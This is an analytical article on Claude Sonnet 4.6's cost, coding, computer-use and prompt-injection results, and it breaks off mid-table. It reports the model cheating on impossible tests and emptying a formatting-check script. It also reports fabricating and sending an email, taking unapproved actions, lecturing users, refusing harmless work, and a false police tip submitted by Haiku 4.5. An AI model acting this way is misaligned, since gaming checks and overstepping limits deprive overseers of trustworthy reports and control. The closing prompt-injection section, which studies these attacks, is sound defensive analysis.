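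Users who had tried both models disagreed about whether the saving was worth it. Petr Baudis used Sonnet 4.6 for most of his work for five days, barely noticed a difference from Opus, and thought the switch was worth the saving, which he put at 30%. Another user found Sonnet 4.6 a step back and would have wanted it at a third of the price. Mowshowitz himself found it "modestly cheaper and faster" and, for most purposes, modestly worse. He recommended it for work at scale where it was good enough, and Opus for conversation.

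In June, *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported that Sonnet 4.6 at max effort took 13.5 minutes per task, the longest of the leading models it compared. Opus 4.8, by then the current Opus, took 6.4 minutes because it used fewer output tokens.

### Cost per task with Sonnet 5

The same June update added cost per task, which is the total cost of running the index divided by the number of tasks in it. This is much closer to what a customer wants to know than the price per token, and the next Sonnet did poorly on it.

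Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) reported on the day of that model's release that it cost $2.29 per task at max effort, about twice as much as Sonnet 4.6 and 15% more than Opus 4.8. On the updated index, Sonnet 5 scored 53 points, compared with 47 for Sonnet 4.6 and 56 for Opus 4.8. It used about 40% more output tokens per task than Sonnet 4.6 and took about three times as many steps in the office work tests. Sonnet thus cost more per task than Opus on the index as a whole, whereas in February it had done so only on individual tests.

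The Decoder's *Claude Sonnet 5 continues Anthropic's pattern of hiding price increases* gives the other figures as about $1.20 for Sonnet 4.6 and $1.97 for Opus 4.8. It argues that prices per token have lost their meaning and that AI companies should publish the cost of a standard task. That seems right, though "hiding" is harsh. Customers got a better model for the extra money, and they could lower its effort setting. According to Anthropic, Sonnet 5 at medium effort is comparable to Sonnet 4.6 at high effort.

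The comparison also used Sonnet 5's standard price of $3 and $15, but developers have paid $2 and $10. At the lower price, the same task would cost about $1.53, which is less than on Opus 4.8 but still over a quarter more than on Sonnet 4.6.

The settings can affect cost per task more than any of these price differences. Artificial Analysis found that Sonnet 5 took around six times as many steps at max effort as at low effort on GDPval-AA. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Terra vs Claude Sonnet 5* lists Sonnet 5's cost with reasoning switched off as $0.42 per task, on a slightly later version of the index. Anthropic now tells customers in its training material that a more expensive model at medium effort can cost less per task than a cheaper one if it finishes in fewer rounds.

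## Coding: test scores, behaviour and developers' verdicts

Sonnet 4.6 scored higher than Sonnet 4.5 and lower than Opus 4.6 on Anthropic's coding tests. The gaps were small on the best-known test, and early users seem to have cared about the model's behaviour at least as much as its scores.

### Fixing bugs in real software

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The model gets a project's code as it was before someone fixed the problem, and the original description of the problem. It has to find the cause and change the code. The benchmark then runs tests that the model hasn't seen, some for the reported problem and some for features that already worked. The fix counts only if all of them pass. OpenAI developed the Verified version, for which human engineers confirmed that the problems were solvable.

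The table gives the results from Anthropic's system card for this test and two others.

| Test | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 79.6% | 80.8% | 77.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 59.1% | 65.4% | 51.0% |
| OpenRCA | 27.9% | 34.9% | 12.9% |

On average, Sonnet 4.6 solved about 398 of the 500 SWE-bench problems, compared with 404 for Opus 4.6 and 386 for Sonnet 4.5. If someone replaced the problems with 500 similar ones, a score near 80% would have a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. Sonnet 4.6 trailed Opus 4.6 by only 1.2. The comparison is more reliable than this suggests because both models attempted the same problems, but it's hard to say by how much without the results for each problem. (Anthropic averaged the scores over several runs. The card gives the number as 10 in one place and 25 in another.)

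By February 2026 the test no longer separated the leading models well. Opus 4.5 scored 80.9%, slightly above its successor, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 80.0%. Contamination is also a particular concern because the original fixes are public.

Anthropic raised Sonnet 4.6's score from 79.6% to 80.2%, about three more problems out of 500, by adding a few instructions to the prompt. It told the model to use its tools as much as possible, "ideally more than 100 times", to write its own tests before attempting the problem, and to look for the root cause. The last two are ordinary good programming practice. An agent that follows these instructions will probably use more tokens. Anthropic used the 79.6% score in its comparison with other models.

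Sonnet 4.6 also scored 75.9% on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 problems in nine programming languages, so it could fix bugs in languages other than Python.

### Working on the command line

Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests a wider range of technical work. Researchers at Stanford University and the Laude Institute developed its 89 tasks, such as building a program from its source code or configuring a server. A model carries out each task by typing commands into a terminal, the text interface programmers use to control a computer. It has to read the output of each command and decide what to do next, within a time limit.

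Anthropic ran every task five times. Sonnet 4.6 closed a little over half the gap between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which left it 6.3 points behind Opus.

Artificial Analysis found the opposite order on its own, harder terminal test. Sonnet 4.6 scored 53% and Opus 4.6 46%, and no model the firm had tested scored higher than Sonnet. Based on this test and the office tasks in GDPval-AA, the firm called Sonnet 4.6 the strongest model it had tested for agentic work.

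The thinking setting may explain the reversal. Artificial Analysis ran both models with adaptive thinking at max effort. Anthropic did the same in most of its tests, but according to the system card, Sonnet 4.6 scored its 59.1% on Terminal-Bench without thinking. If Opus 4.6 ran with thinking on, Anthropic's comparison put Sonnet at a disadvantage.

The tasks and equipment also differed. Anthropic guaranteed each task the computing resources the benchmark specifies and let it use up to three times as much before stopping it. This can affect the score, because a correct solution fails if the machine runs out of memory. With only 89 tasks, a gap of 6.3 points is between five and six tasks. Neither result shows which model was better in the terminal.

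Opus 4.6 has a clearer lead on OpenRCA. The test has 335 software failures from a telecom company, a bank and an online marketplace, with 68.5 gigabytes of logs and measurements. The model must identify which component failed first, when and why. Sonnet 4.6 scored more than twice as high as Sonnet 4.5, but under 28%. Anthropic cautions that the test is simpler than real life because it contains few failures that spread through long chains of connected services.

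### What early users preferred in Claude Code

Anthropic reported that early users of Claude Code preferred Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 4.5 70% of the time and to Opus 4.5 59% of the time. The second result is more surprising because Opus 4.5 scored higher than Sonnet 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified. But that test only checks whether the finished code works, and people who maintain the code also care whether it is easy to read and whether the model changed more than they asked for.

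The reasons Anthropic gives fit this explanation. Users said that Sonnet 4.6 read the surrounding code more effectively before changing it and put shared logic in one place, whereas Sonnet 4.5 tended to duplicate it. Duplicated code may pass every test, but the next programmer has to fix each bug in several places. Users also found the new model less frustrating in long sessions. Compared with Opus 4.5, they rated it less prone to overengineering and "laziness" and better at following instructions. They also reported fewer hallucinations and said it finished multi-step tasks more reliably.

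The number of comparisons was not published, and it matters most for the 59% figure. With 100 independent comparisons, the margin of error would be about 10 points, so the two models could have been equally popular. With 1,000, the margin would be about 3 points, and the preference for Sonnet would be clear. The 70% figure would be convincing with either number of comparisons.

It is also unclear what tasks the users worked on and whether they knew which model they were using. People who know they have the new model may expect it to be better. If most of the tasks were small edits, users might not have the same preference when restructuring a large program, for which Anthropic still recommended Opus 4.6. A blind test on a published list of tasks would have addressed both problems.

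### How the model behaved while coding

Anthropic also tests the working habits that users described, using more than a hundred realistic coding scenarios. Many contain a trap. For instance, the user may be convinced of a wrong explanation for a bug, or supply a command that would destroy data. In other scenarios the task is simple but the code around it is messy, which can lead the model to explore for too long.

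Anthropic introduced this test in the system card for Opus 4.6, where it explains that Opus 4.5 read every transcript and graded it from 1 to 10 on six dimensions. The table shows how Sonnet 4.6 did.

| Dimension | What a good agent does | Sonnet 4.6 against Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Respects what the user wants and handles ambiguity sensibly | Level |
| Safety | Takes care before destructive or irreversible steps | Better |
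| Verification | Reads files and checks assumptions before acting | Better |
| Efficiency | Explores with a purpose and stays on the task | Better |
| Adaptability | Tries something else when an approach fails | Level |
| Honesty | Bases its claims on what its tools actually returned | Not stated |

Sonnet 4.6 also improved on Sonnet 4.5 in all six dimensions, though only modestly in honesty. Anthropic says that Sonnet 4.6 is its strongest model on the other five and that it matched or beat Opus 4.6 on "most" dimensions, so Opus 4.6 was probably better on honesty. This doesn't contradict the early users who reported fewer hallucinations, because they were comparing Sonnet 4.6 with older models.

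Sonnet 4.6 improved at verification because it consistently read a file before editing it, read it again afterwards and ran the tests. When it reviewed other people's code, it found bugs that the existing tests had missed, such as code that silently cut text short or rounded numbers inconsistently.

Sonnet 4.6 was less sceptical of written notes. In one scenario, the project contained a file presented as the record of a bug investigation, but its conclusions were nonsensical. The model was liable to believe them without checking the code. This matters in practice because large projects often contain outdated comments and documents.

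Efficiency had been a weakness of Opus 4.6. When asked to correct three known values in a settings file, for example, it sometimes studied the surrounding code at length first. Sonnet 4.6 typically handled well-specified tasks with few tool calls, though it too sometimes investigated when the user had asked for a simple action. This is consistent with its high token use in independent tests, because a model can make few tool calls and still write a lot of reasoning between them, particularly at max effort.

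When a user asked for something dangerous or unwise, Sonnet 4.6 took more care than the other two models to raise concerns and ask for confirmation. But it occasionally lectured users, while other models voiced their concern and then did what the user asked.

Anthropic at first showed the scores only in a chart. According to a summary of its later system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 both scored 8.4 for instruction following. On safety, Sonnet scored 8.8 and Opus 8.6. With an added prompt that Anthropic says emphasises following instructions and checking in with the user, Sonnet's scores rose to 8.8 for instruction following and 9.8 for safety.

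A developer could therefore gain a full point on safety by changing the prompt, which is five times the difference between the two models. A lead of 0.2 on a ten-point scale is also weak evidence when another Claude model does the grading. The larger improvement over Sonnet 4.5 is more convincing, especially since the early users noticed similar changes.

### Cheating on impossible tasks

A coding agent can often make the tests pass without solving the problem. For example, if a program should convert any date into another format but the tests cover only five dates, the agent could write code that recognises those five and returns the expected answers. AI researchers call such shortcuts reward hacking, because training rewards a model for passing the tests, and it may learn to do only that.

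Anthropic tests its models for cheating on a set of difficult but solvable coding problems on which earlier models often cheated. Another AI model checks the solutions for signs of cheating, and Anthropic also runs hidden tests with slightly different cases, which code written only to pass the visible tests will fail. Sonnet 4.6 had a cheating rate of 0% on both measures, as did Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 had 1% on both, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 had 6% and 3%, respectively.

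The other test uses problems that have no solution. The model can keep trying until it gives up or cheats. Anthropic runs the test twice, first with minimal instructions. In the second run, it prompts the model to find a general solution, not to write code for specific test cases, and to report any unreasonable problem.

| Model | Cheated, minimal instructions | Cheated when told not to |
|---|---|---|
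| Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 28% |
| Opus 4.6 | 50% | 23% |
| Opus 4.5 | 55% | 35% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 20% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 23% |

Sonnet 4.6 cheated less than Opus 4.6 by default, but telling it not to cheat reduced its cheating by only 30%, compared with over half for Opus 4.6. Anthropic describes Sonnet 4.6 as a modest improvement over Sonnet 4.5. That is true only of its default behaviour, because Sonnet 4.6 cheated more often than Sonnet 4.5 when told not to.

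The differences may be partly chance, because the test is probably small. The summary of the Mythos Preview card gives more exact rates for Sonnet 4.6, 40.0% and 27.5%, and all the rates in the table fit a test with 40 attempts per model. If so, Sonnet 4.6 cheated 11 times after the warning, Opus 4.6 nine times and Sonnet 4.5 eight times, and these differences are too small to rank the models reliably.

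The 40% also doesn't mean that Sonnet 4.6 cheated in 40% of ordinary programming. Anthropic chose these tasks so that the only alternative to cheating was to give up. But real projects do contain tests that are wrong and requests that nobody can fulfil, and a user who isn't expecting a shortcut may not notice one. During Anthropic's internal trial of Sonnet 4.6, the model sometimes got around a check of code formatting by replacing the script that performed it with an empty file. (It also took unapproved shortcuts when operating software on screen, and did so more often than earlier models.)

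Telling the model not to cheat is worthwhile, but more than a quarter of the cases of cheating remain, so developers still need to check what it changed.

### Customers' praise and independent evidence

Anthropic's launch post also quotes companies that had tried the model early. Rakuten AI said Sonnet 4.6 produced the best iPhone app code it had tested, with better architecture and closer attention to the specification. Other customers praised its fixes in large codebases and the look of the web pages it built, and said they needed fewer rounds of correction.

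Another customer wrote that Sonnet 4.6 had "meaningfully closed the gap with Opus on bug detection", which let the customer run more AI reviewers in parallel without spending more. The arithmetic is plausible, since five reviews by Sonnet 4.6 cost as much as three by Opus 4.6 if both models use the same number of tokens. The additional reviewers may also find different bugs.

None of the quotations about coding includes a test score, so they are better evidence of what Sonnet 4.6 could do well than of how often it did so. The independent users whose reactions Mowshowitz collected were more divided.

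Researchers have since tested instruction following, one of the qualities that early users praised. Developers often give a coding agent standing instructions in a configuration file, such as a rule about how to document every function. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) measured how often models followed such instructions. With the files arranged in the same way, Sonnet 4.6 complied about 68% of the time and Opus 4.6 55%. Opus 4.6 never complied in 544 baseline cases, which presumably omitted the instruction, so the models' compliance was not accidental.

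This result supports the view that Sonnet 4.6 was good at following instructions, and is more favourable to Sonnet than the tie in Anthropic's behaviour test. It is probably less certain than the paper's p-value of under 0.0001 suggests. The published statistics imply about 540 observations per model, but those for Opus 4.6 come from only 49 runs, and observations from the same run are likely to be similar. The paper also classes the effect as small, and Sonnet 4.6 still needs supervision because it ignored a standing instruction a third of the time.

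The study also included Opus 4.7, but that model required a newer version of Claude Code, which switched on adaptive thinking by default. Readers therefore can't tell whether the model or the setting caused a change in the results.

*Software Delegation Contracts* (2026) studied how easily a person can review a coding agent's work. It covered 64 runs of Claude Code, using Haiku 4.5 and the stronger Sonnet 4.6. The agents were not told they were part of a study. Each worked on a fresh copy of a project, without network access or permission to install software, and could report on its work only in its final message.

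No AI model takes part in the scoring, which avoids a weakness of Anthropic's behaviour test. A program checks which files the agent changed, whether it had permission to change them and whether it took any forbidden actions. The program then runs acceptance tests that the agent never saw. If the task was to rename a function, for instance, the tests check that the code still behaves the same and that the old name is gone. With only ten main tasks, the study is too small to rank models, but companies could use the same method on their own code before choosing a model.

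### How the current Sonnet models compare

Sonnet 4.6 is no longer a strong coding model by current standards. In the system card for Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports clear coding gains over Sonnet 4.6, though Sonnet 5 still trailed the larger Opus and Mythos models on almost all tests. Early testers told Anthropic that Sonnet 5 checked its own work without being asked.

Anthropic has also moved to harder tests. The Sonnet 5 card includes SWE-bench Pro, which *Claude Sonnet 5 Benchmarks Explained* (Zeeb, 2026) treats as the main coding result. For Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic reports 70.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 10.3% for Sonnet 5. That 10.3% is not comparable with Sonnet 4.6's 59.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, because version 4.0 is far harder. Sonnet 4.6 would probably do no better on it than Sonnet 5 did.

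Sonnet 5.5 even scored higher than Opus 5.5, the larger model of its generation. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits it reserved* that Opus got 66.4% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 at its highest effort setting. Anthropic still says Opus is clearly stronger at open-ended work that needs sustained judgement.

An independent test produced the same order. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) tested 16 coding agents on making 32 programs run faster without breaking them. Sonnet 5.5 came first with 67.4%, followed by Opus 5.5 with 59.4% and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol with 49.2%. Each Claude model at least doubled the speed of 22 or more programs. Sonnet's lead over the other companies' models is much larger than chance would explain, but each agent had only one attempt per task, so Sonnet's lead over Opus is less certain.

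More effort can still produce a worse result. Willison (2026), in *Claude Sonnet 5.5*, found Sonnet 5.5 almost as good as Opus 5.5 on some coding tasks. But when he asked it at max effort for code that draws a pelican riding a bicycle, it used up its 128,000 tokens on reasoning and produced no picture, at a cost of $1.28. One effort level lower, it drew a good one in 41 seconds for less than six cents.

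## Using a computer by screen, mouse and keyboard

A coding agent works through files and typed commands. Many office programs can't be operated this way, so people use them by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Sonnet 4.6 can do the same through computer use.

According to Anthropic, almost every organisation has software it can't easily automate, including specialised systems that are older than modern APIs. If a program has an API, other software can send it a customer's new address in a single message. Without one, the organisation can pay for a custom connection, have an employee type in the address, or use a model that can operate the program through its screen.

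### How the model operates a program

Computer use is a loop. The developer's program takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the user's request. The model replies with an action, such as a click at a particular point on the screen, a keystroke or some text to type. The program carries out the action and sends the model a new screenshot. The loop continues until the model reports that it has finished or the number of steps reaches a limit.

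Suppose a clerk at an insurance company asks the model to copy a claim from an email into a three-page web form. The first screenshot shows an empty box for the policy number. The model clicks the box, types the number, fills in the date of the accident and clicks "Next". The new screenshot shows the same page with an error message, because the date must be written with the day first, then the month. The model corrects the date and tries again.

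The second page lists the types of damage in a drop-down menu. The options are hidden until the menu is open, so the model has to open it and wait for another screenshot before choosing one. The third page shows a summary, which a careful model compares with the email before clicking "Submit", since a submitted claim may be hard to withdraw.

The whole form might take 30 actions. If the model got each one right 99% of the time and could never recover from a mistake, it would complete 0.99^30, or about 74%, of such forms. In practice it can do better, because the next screenshot often reveals the mistake, as it did with the date. But screenshots also use input tokens, so an API is probably still cheaper and more reliable if the program has one.

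### The score on OSWorld-Verified, and its correction

The main test of computer use is OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld. The model is given tasks such as editing a document, finding something on the web or managing files, to do with mouse and keyboard on a simulated computer running Ubuntu, a Linux operating system. Anthropic allowed at most 100 actions per task and averaged first-attempt results over five runs.

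The table shows the results from February, along with those of WebArena, a test of using websites.

| Test | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 72.5% | 72.7% | 66.3% | 61.4% |
| WebArena | 65.6% | 68.0% | 65.3% | 58.5% |

On OSWorld-Verified, Sonnet 4.6 scored about the same as Opus 4.6. Anthropic's version of the test has 361 tasks, so the difference of 0.2 percentage points between them is less than one task. The improvement over Sonnet 4.5 is about 40 tasks, far more than chance would explain.

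Anthropic later found that the February score was too low. According to the system card for Sonnet 5, Anthropic fixed a bug in the tool that lets the model zoom in on part of the screen, which had caused problems when the model sent several actions at once. It also raised the limit on what the model can write in one turn from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. With these changes, Sonnet 4.6 scored 78.5%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Sonnet 5 closes the gap*.

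The model had not changed, but it now solved about 22 more tasks. If Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 with the same bug and token limit in February, that model's score was probably too low as well, and it's unclear whether the two models would still be level. The correction shows how much a benchmark score can depend on the software around the model. A company whose own program cuts the model off early, or handles its clicks badly, could easily get worse results than Anthropic did.

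### Sixteen months of progress

Anthropic released its first model for general computer use in October 2024, a version of Sonnet 3.5. At the time, the company called the feature experimental and "at times cumbersome and error-prone". According to Anthropic, the Sonnet models have made steady gains on OSWorld since then.

| Date | Model | Score | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Sonnet 3.5 | 14.9% | Original OSWorld |
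| September 2025 | Sonnet 4.5 | 61.4% | OSWorld-Verified |
| February 2026 | Sonnet 4.6 | 72.5% | OSWorld-Verified |
| June 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, tested again | 78.5% | OSWorld-Verified, corrected set-up |
| June 2026 | Sonnet 5 | 81.2% | OSWorld-Verified, corrected set-up |

The score for 2024 comes from GReverse's *How Claude's Computer Use Accuracy Soared from 15% to 72.5%* (2026), a blog post, and fits Anthropic's statement that the early scores were "in the teens". (GReverse connects the rise with Anthropic's purchase of Vercept, a startup working on computer use. But by its own account the purchase and the new score came in the same week, which is too late for Vercept to have helped train the model.)

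GReverse calls the improvement fivefold, but part of it may come from the change from the original OSWorld test to OSWorld-Verified. *Claude Computer Use Preview*, a page on the AI news aggregator gentic.news, gives the 2024 model 31.3% on OSWorld-Verified with at most 50 actions per task. If that is right, the original test understated the early model's score by about half, and the score had only a little more than doubled by February 2026. The aggregator may be wrong, but progress was fast on either figure.

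Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 can be compared more safely because both scores come from OSWorld-Verified. Sonnet 4.5 failed 38.6% of the tasks, and Sonnet 4.6, released less than five months later, failed 27.5%. Sonnet 5's launch score was 8.7 points higher than Sonnet 4.6's, but 6 of those points came from the corrected set-up.

### Better than people?

The human baseline for the benchmark is 72.4%, according to gentic.news. Sonnet 4.6 matched it in February and was six points above it after the correction. But Anthropic wrote at launch that the model "certainly still lags behind the most skilled humans at using computers".

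Both can be true, because the baseline is an average. gentic.news calls the testers experts, but they failed more than a quarter of the tasks, so they either didn't know all the programs well or had trouble with unclear instructions. Someone who works with spreadsheets every day would probably do better on the spreadsheet tasks. If the testers took the original OSWorld, before its developers revised the tasks, their score may also be too low to compare fairly with scores on the Verified version.

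The benchmark also leaves out much of what makes a skilled person useful. Its tasks are separate from each other, and mistakes on a simulated computer have no real consequences. At work, it matters a lot whether someone who gets stuck asks for help or makes something up. Sonnet 4.6 sometimes made things up instead of asking, which its OSWorld score doesn't reflect.

### Websites and insurance forms

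WebArena uses copies of websites that the testers run themselves, including an online shop, a content management system and collaboration tools. Sonnet 4.6 closed three quarters of the gap between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on this test. Anthropic let the models read the underlying structure of each page as well as screenshots, so the result doesn't purely measure how well they use a screen.

WebTactix scored 74.3% and OAgent 71.6%, both higher than any Claude model. Both systems have several agents working together, and many of the top systems also use instructions written for particular websites. Anthropic used a single model with general instructions, which is closer to what a customer would get when using Sonnet 4.6 on an unfamiliar site. OpenAI's computer-using agent scored 58.1%, about the same as Sonnet 4.5.

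Comparisons with other companies' scores are only approximate, because Anthropic changed part of the grading. An AI model judges the answers that don't have to match the reference word for word, and Anthropic replaced the usual judge, GPT-4, with Sonnet 4.5 and rewrote its instructions. These changes should matter less when comparing Claude models with each other.

WebArena-Verified revises WebArena by checking every task and removing ambiguous criteria and overly strict text matching. Sonnet 4.6 beat Opus 4.6 on the full set. Anthropic doesn't claim the same for the subset of 258 hard problems, so Opus was probably at least as good on those.

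One customer quoted in the launch post reported a much higher score for Sonnet 4.6. The model got 94% on the customer's own insurance benchmark, the best result of any model the customer had tested for computer use. The uses it mentioned were taking in insurance applications and recording the first report of a claim, much like the web form in the example above.

It makes sense that the model did better here than on OSWorld-Verified, where the tasks cover many different programs. An insurer needs the model to do only a few kinds of task well, and can write instructions for each one. But the customer doesn't give the test's size or the other models' scores. At 94%, an insurer that processed 1,000 claims a day would have about 60 failures a day to find and correct. That is manageable if the model reports that it got stuck, but much harder if it submits a wrong claim without comment.

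### Workarounds when a task is impossible

To test what the model does when it gets stuck, Anthropic altered the test computers so that the intended solution no longer worked, and added an obviously unwanted workaround, such as a hidden API or login details the model had no permission to use. A good agent would report the problem or ask the user what to do. Anthropic calls the model over-eager if it works around the problem without asking.

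Sonnet 4.6 was substantially more over-eager than earlier models, including Opus 4.6. For example, when the user asked it to forward an email that didn't exist, it occasionally wrote one using invented information and sent it. It also created a missing code repository without the user's approval. Anthropic considers these workarounds similar in kind to those of earlier models, and not much more worrying, but they happened more often. Employees who tried the model before its release noticed the same tendency.

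Fabrication like the invented email matters more on a live computer than in a chat. A user can still check a supplier's price that a chatbot made up, but if an agent emails a made-up price to a colleague, the colleague has no reason to doubt that it came from the supplier.

Anthropic easily reduced over-eager actions by adding an instruction against them to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). Sonnet 4.6 largely followed this instruction, whereas the same approach worked less well on Opus 4.6. On impossible coding tasks, however, an instruction not to cheat had less effect on Sonnet 4.6 than on Opus 4.6. Developers can't assume that an instruction that works in one setting will work as well in another.

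Developers who let Sonnet 4.6 operate a computer should include such an instruction. Preferably, their program should also ask for confirmation before the model sends or submits anything, since that check doesn't depend on the model following its instructions.

### Harmful requests on screen

The February results on harmful requests seem contradictory. Anthropic gave the models 112 harmful tasks on an isolated computer. The tasks involved surveillance, producing and spreading harmful content, and large-scale abuse. Anthropic ran each task with and without extended thinking, for 224 attempts in total. Sonnet 4.6 refused 99.38%, compared with 88.34% for Opus 4.6 and 86.08% for Sonnet 4.5.

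In a separate, smaller investigation, Sonnet 4.6 completed simple spreadsheet work that was clearly for criminal enterprises, including organ theft and human trafficking. It would refuse the same tasks outside a graphical interface. It also refused some harmless requests for flimsy reasons. In one case, it declined to work with a company's password-protected personnel files even though the user had given it the password.

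One possible explanation is that the harm is more obvious in one test than in the other. A request to spy on someone is plainly harmful, but when asked to sort a table by date, the model has to notice from the table's contents that it is helping traffickers. Its safety training may also have included more text conversations than screenshots. Both explanations are guesses. Anthropic had reported a few days earlier that Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were also easier to misuse when working through a graphical interface, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*.

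Anthropic writes that Sonnet 4.6 refused "all but one" of the malicious requests, but 223 refusals out of 224 would be 99.55%, not 99.38%. The scores of Opus 4.5 (88.39%) and Haiku 4.5 (77.68%) do match whole numbers of refusals out of 224 (198 and 174). A single failure gives 99.38% only if there were about 160 attempts, so Anthropic may have left some 60 attempts out of the calculation for Sonnet 4.6.

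In June, Anthropic reported a lower refusal rate for Sonnet 4.6 in the system card for Sonnet 5, at 84.82% on its 112 harmful computer tasks. That is 190 refusals out of 224 attempts, so the model went along with harmful requests 34 times, compared with once in the February results. Anthropic describes the set of tasks as unchanged from its previous system card and doesn't explain the difference alongside the result. It may have changed the grading or the set-up, or the attempts missing from the February results may have included many of the failures.

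The June figure is more believable. It fits the full number of attempts and puts Sonnet 4.6 close to the other Claude models instead of far ahead of them. It also removes most of the contradiction with the spreadsheet tests, since a model that complies with 15% of openly harmful requests will probably also comply with some less obvious ones. The apparent improvement over Sonnet 4.5 may not have been real.

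### Unintended actions on real websites

All of these tests used simulated computers or copies of websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude models acted on real websites, some run by US government agencies. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of a web-fetching tool. Anthropic says the cases had minimal impact.

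The best-known case involved Haiku 4.5, not Sonnet 4.6. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. Anthropic's summary of the four kinds of action refers only to "Claude", so it doesn't connect any of them to Sonnet 4.6 specifically.

The police case is still relevant because it resembles the invented email. Haiku 4.5 was assigned to think up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model found a page with a tip form and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page contained no description of the perpetrator.

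Anthropic had forbidden the model to sign up or log in anywhere, buy anything, give personal details or send anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. Listing forbidden actions worked well for Sonnet 4.6, but such a list covers only what its author thought of. The police marked the tip as spam and didn't investigate it, but criticised the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it is confident that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

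### Computer use after Sonnet 4.6

Sonnet 4.6 is no longer among the best models at computer use. Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, ranked first on OSWorld-Verified with 83.4%, according to gentic.news' *Claude Opus 4.8*. Sonnet 5 followed in June with 81.2%. Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, so the best score today is probably higher.

According to Anthropic, Sonnet 5 beat Sonnet 4.6 on the test across the effort levels Anthropic compared, and was much more cost-efficient at medium effort. Customers can therefore get better results from Sonnet 5 without paying for its longest reasoning.

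Refusals of harmful computer tasks have not improved in the same way. Sonnet 5 refused 84.68% of the 112 computer tasks, practically the same as Sonnet 4.6, although Anthropic announced that it was better at refusing malicious requests, which is true for coding. Opus 4.8 refused slightly fewer, at 81.70%, and Claude Mythos Preview refused the most of the models compared, at 93.75%. A more capable model that refuses no more often can do more harm when it complies, so companies that offer computer use to the public still need their own checks on what people ask the model to do.

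## Resistance to hidden instructions (prompt injection)

A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in text that an agent reads but its user didn't write, such as an email or a web page. The model may mistake it for the user's own instruction. In the system card for Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic called the model "a major improvement" over Sonnet 4.5 in resisting these attacks. The February results support this for coding and web browsing, but less clearly for operating a computer through its screen. Tougher tests in June showed that Sonnet 4.6 was still far from immune.

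### How an email can give orders

Suppose someone asks an agent to summarise the day's email. One message is a gardening newsletter in which the writer asks any AI reading it to end its summary with a pancake recipe. An agent that resists the injection summarises the newsletter without adding the recipe, and perhaps mentions the request.

A recipe is harmless, but the same mistake could make an agent forward the user's private messages to a stranger, an example Anthropic gives on its Transparency Hub.

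The mistake is possible because the model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the newsletter as one sequence of tokens. Markers can show where each part begins, but nothing forces the model to treat the newsletter only as information. It has to learn this in training, which also teaches it to follow instructions in ordinary language. Language models lack the strict separation available in conventional software, where a programmer can tell a database to treat whatever a customer types into the name field as a name and never as a command.

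The model also can't ignore every instruction in a document, because some may be part of the user's task, such as the steps in a manual the user asks it to follow. It has to judge from the context what the user would want, and an attacker tries to mislead it. Conventional security tools don't help much, because they look for known patterns of malicious code. Carter Rees of the company Reputation told VentureBeat that an injection can consist of innocuous words and has nothing in common with those patterns.

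Attackers don't need to know their victims either. As Anthropic points out in the system card for Opus 4.6, a single instruction on a public web page can affect any agent that reads the page. The danger is greatest when the agent can both see private data and take actions, because it can then send the data elsewhere.

### The defences

A developer can train the model to follow the user's request when other text contradicts it. This protects the model wherever it runs, but the strength of the protection depends on how well the model has learned this behavior.

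Anthropic also uses classifiers, separate programs that look for injections in what the agent reads and alert the model. They are on by default in many of Anthropic's agent products. The version introduced with Opus 4.6 had a false alarm rate 15 times lower in real traffic than the previous one, so it interrupted ordinary work less often. But VentureBeat reported in its article on Opus 4.8 that customers who use the API get the model without these safeguards. The results without safeguards are therefore the relevant ones for a company that builds its own agent, unless it adds safeguards itself.

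Finally, the agent's program can ask for confirmation before important actions, which also helps against over-eager behaviour. This works as long as the user reads the request before approving it. Expecting users to spot attacks themselves is less reasonable. VentureBeat quotes Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, as saying that it isn't fair to tell people who don't program to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection".

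### Coding

Anthropic tested the models with Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. Shade refines its attacks as it goes, which makes it a better test than a fixed list of known attacks, because a model that resists every attack on a list may still be vulnerable to new ones.

The attack success rate here can mean either the share of single attempts that work or the share of goals the attacker achieves at least once in 200 attempts. The table shows the second measure for coding.

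| Model | Extended thinking | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | On | 0% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Off | 7.5% | 5.0% |
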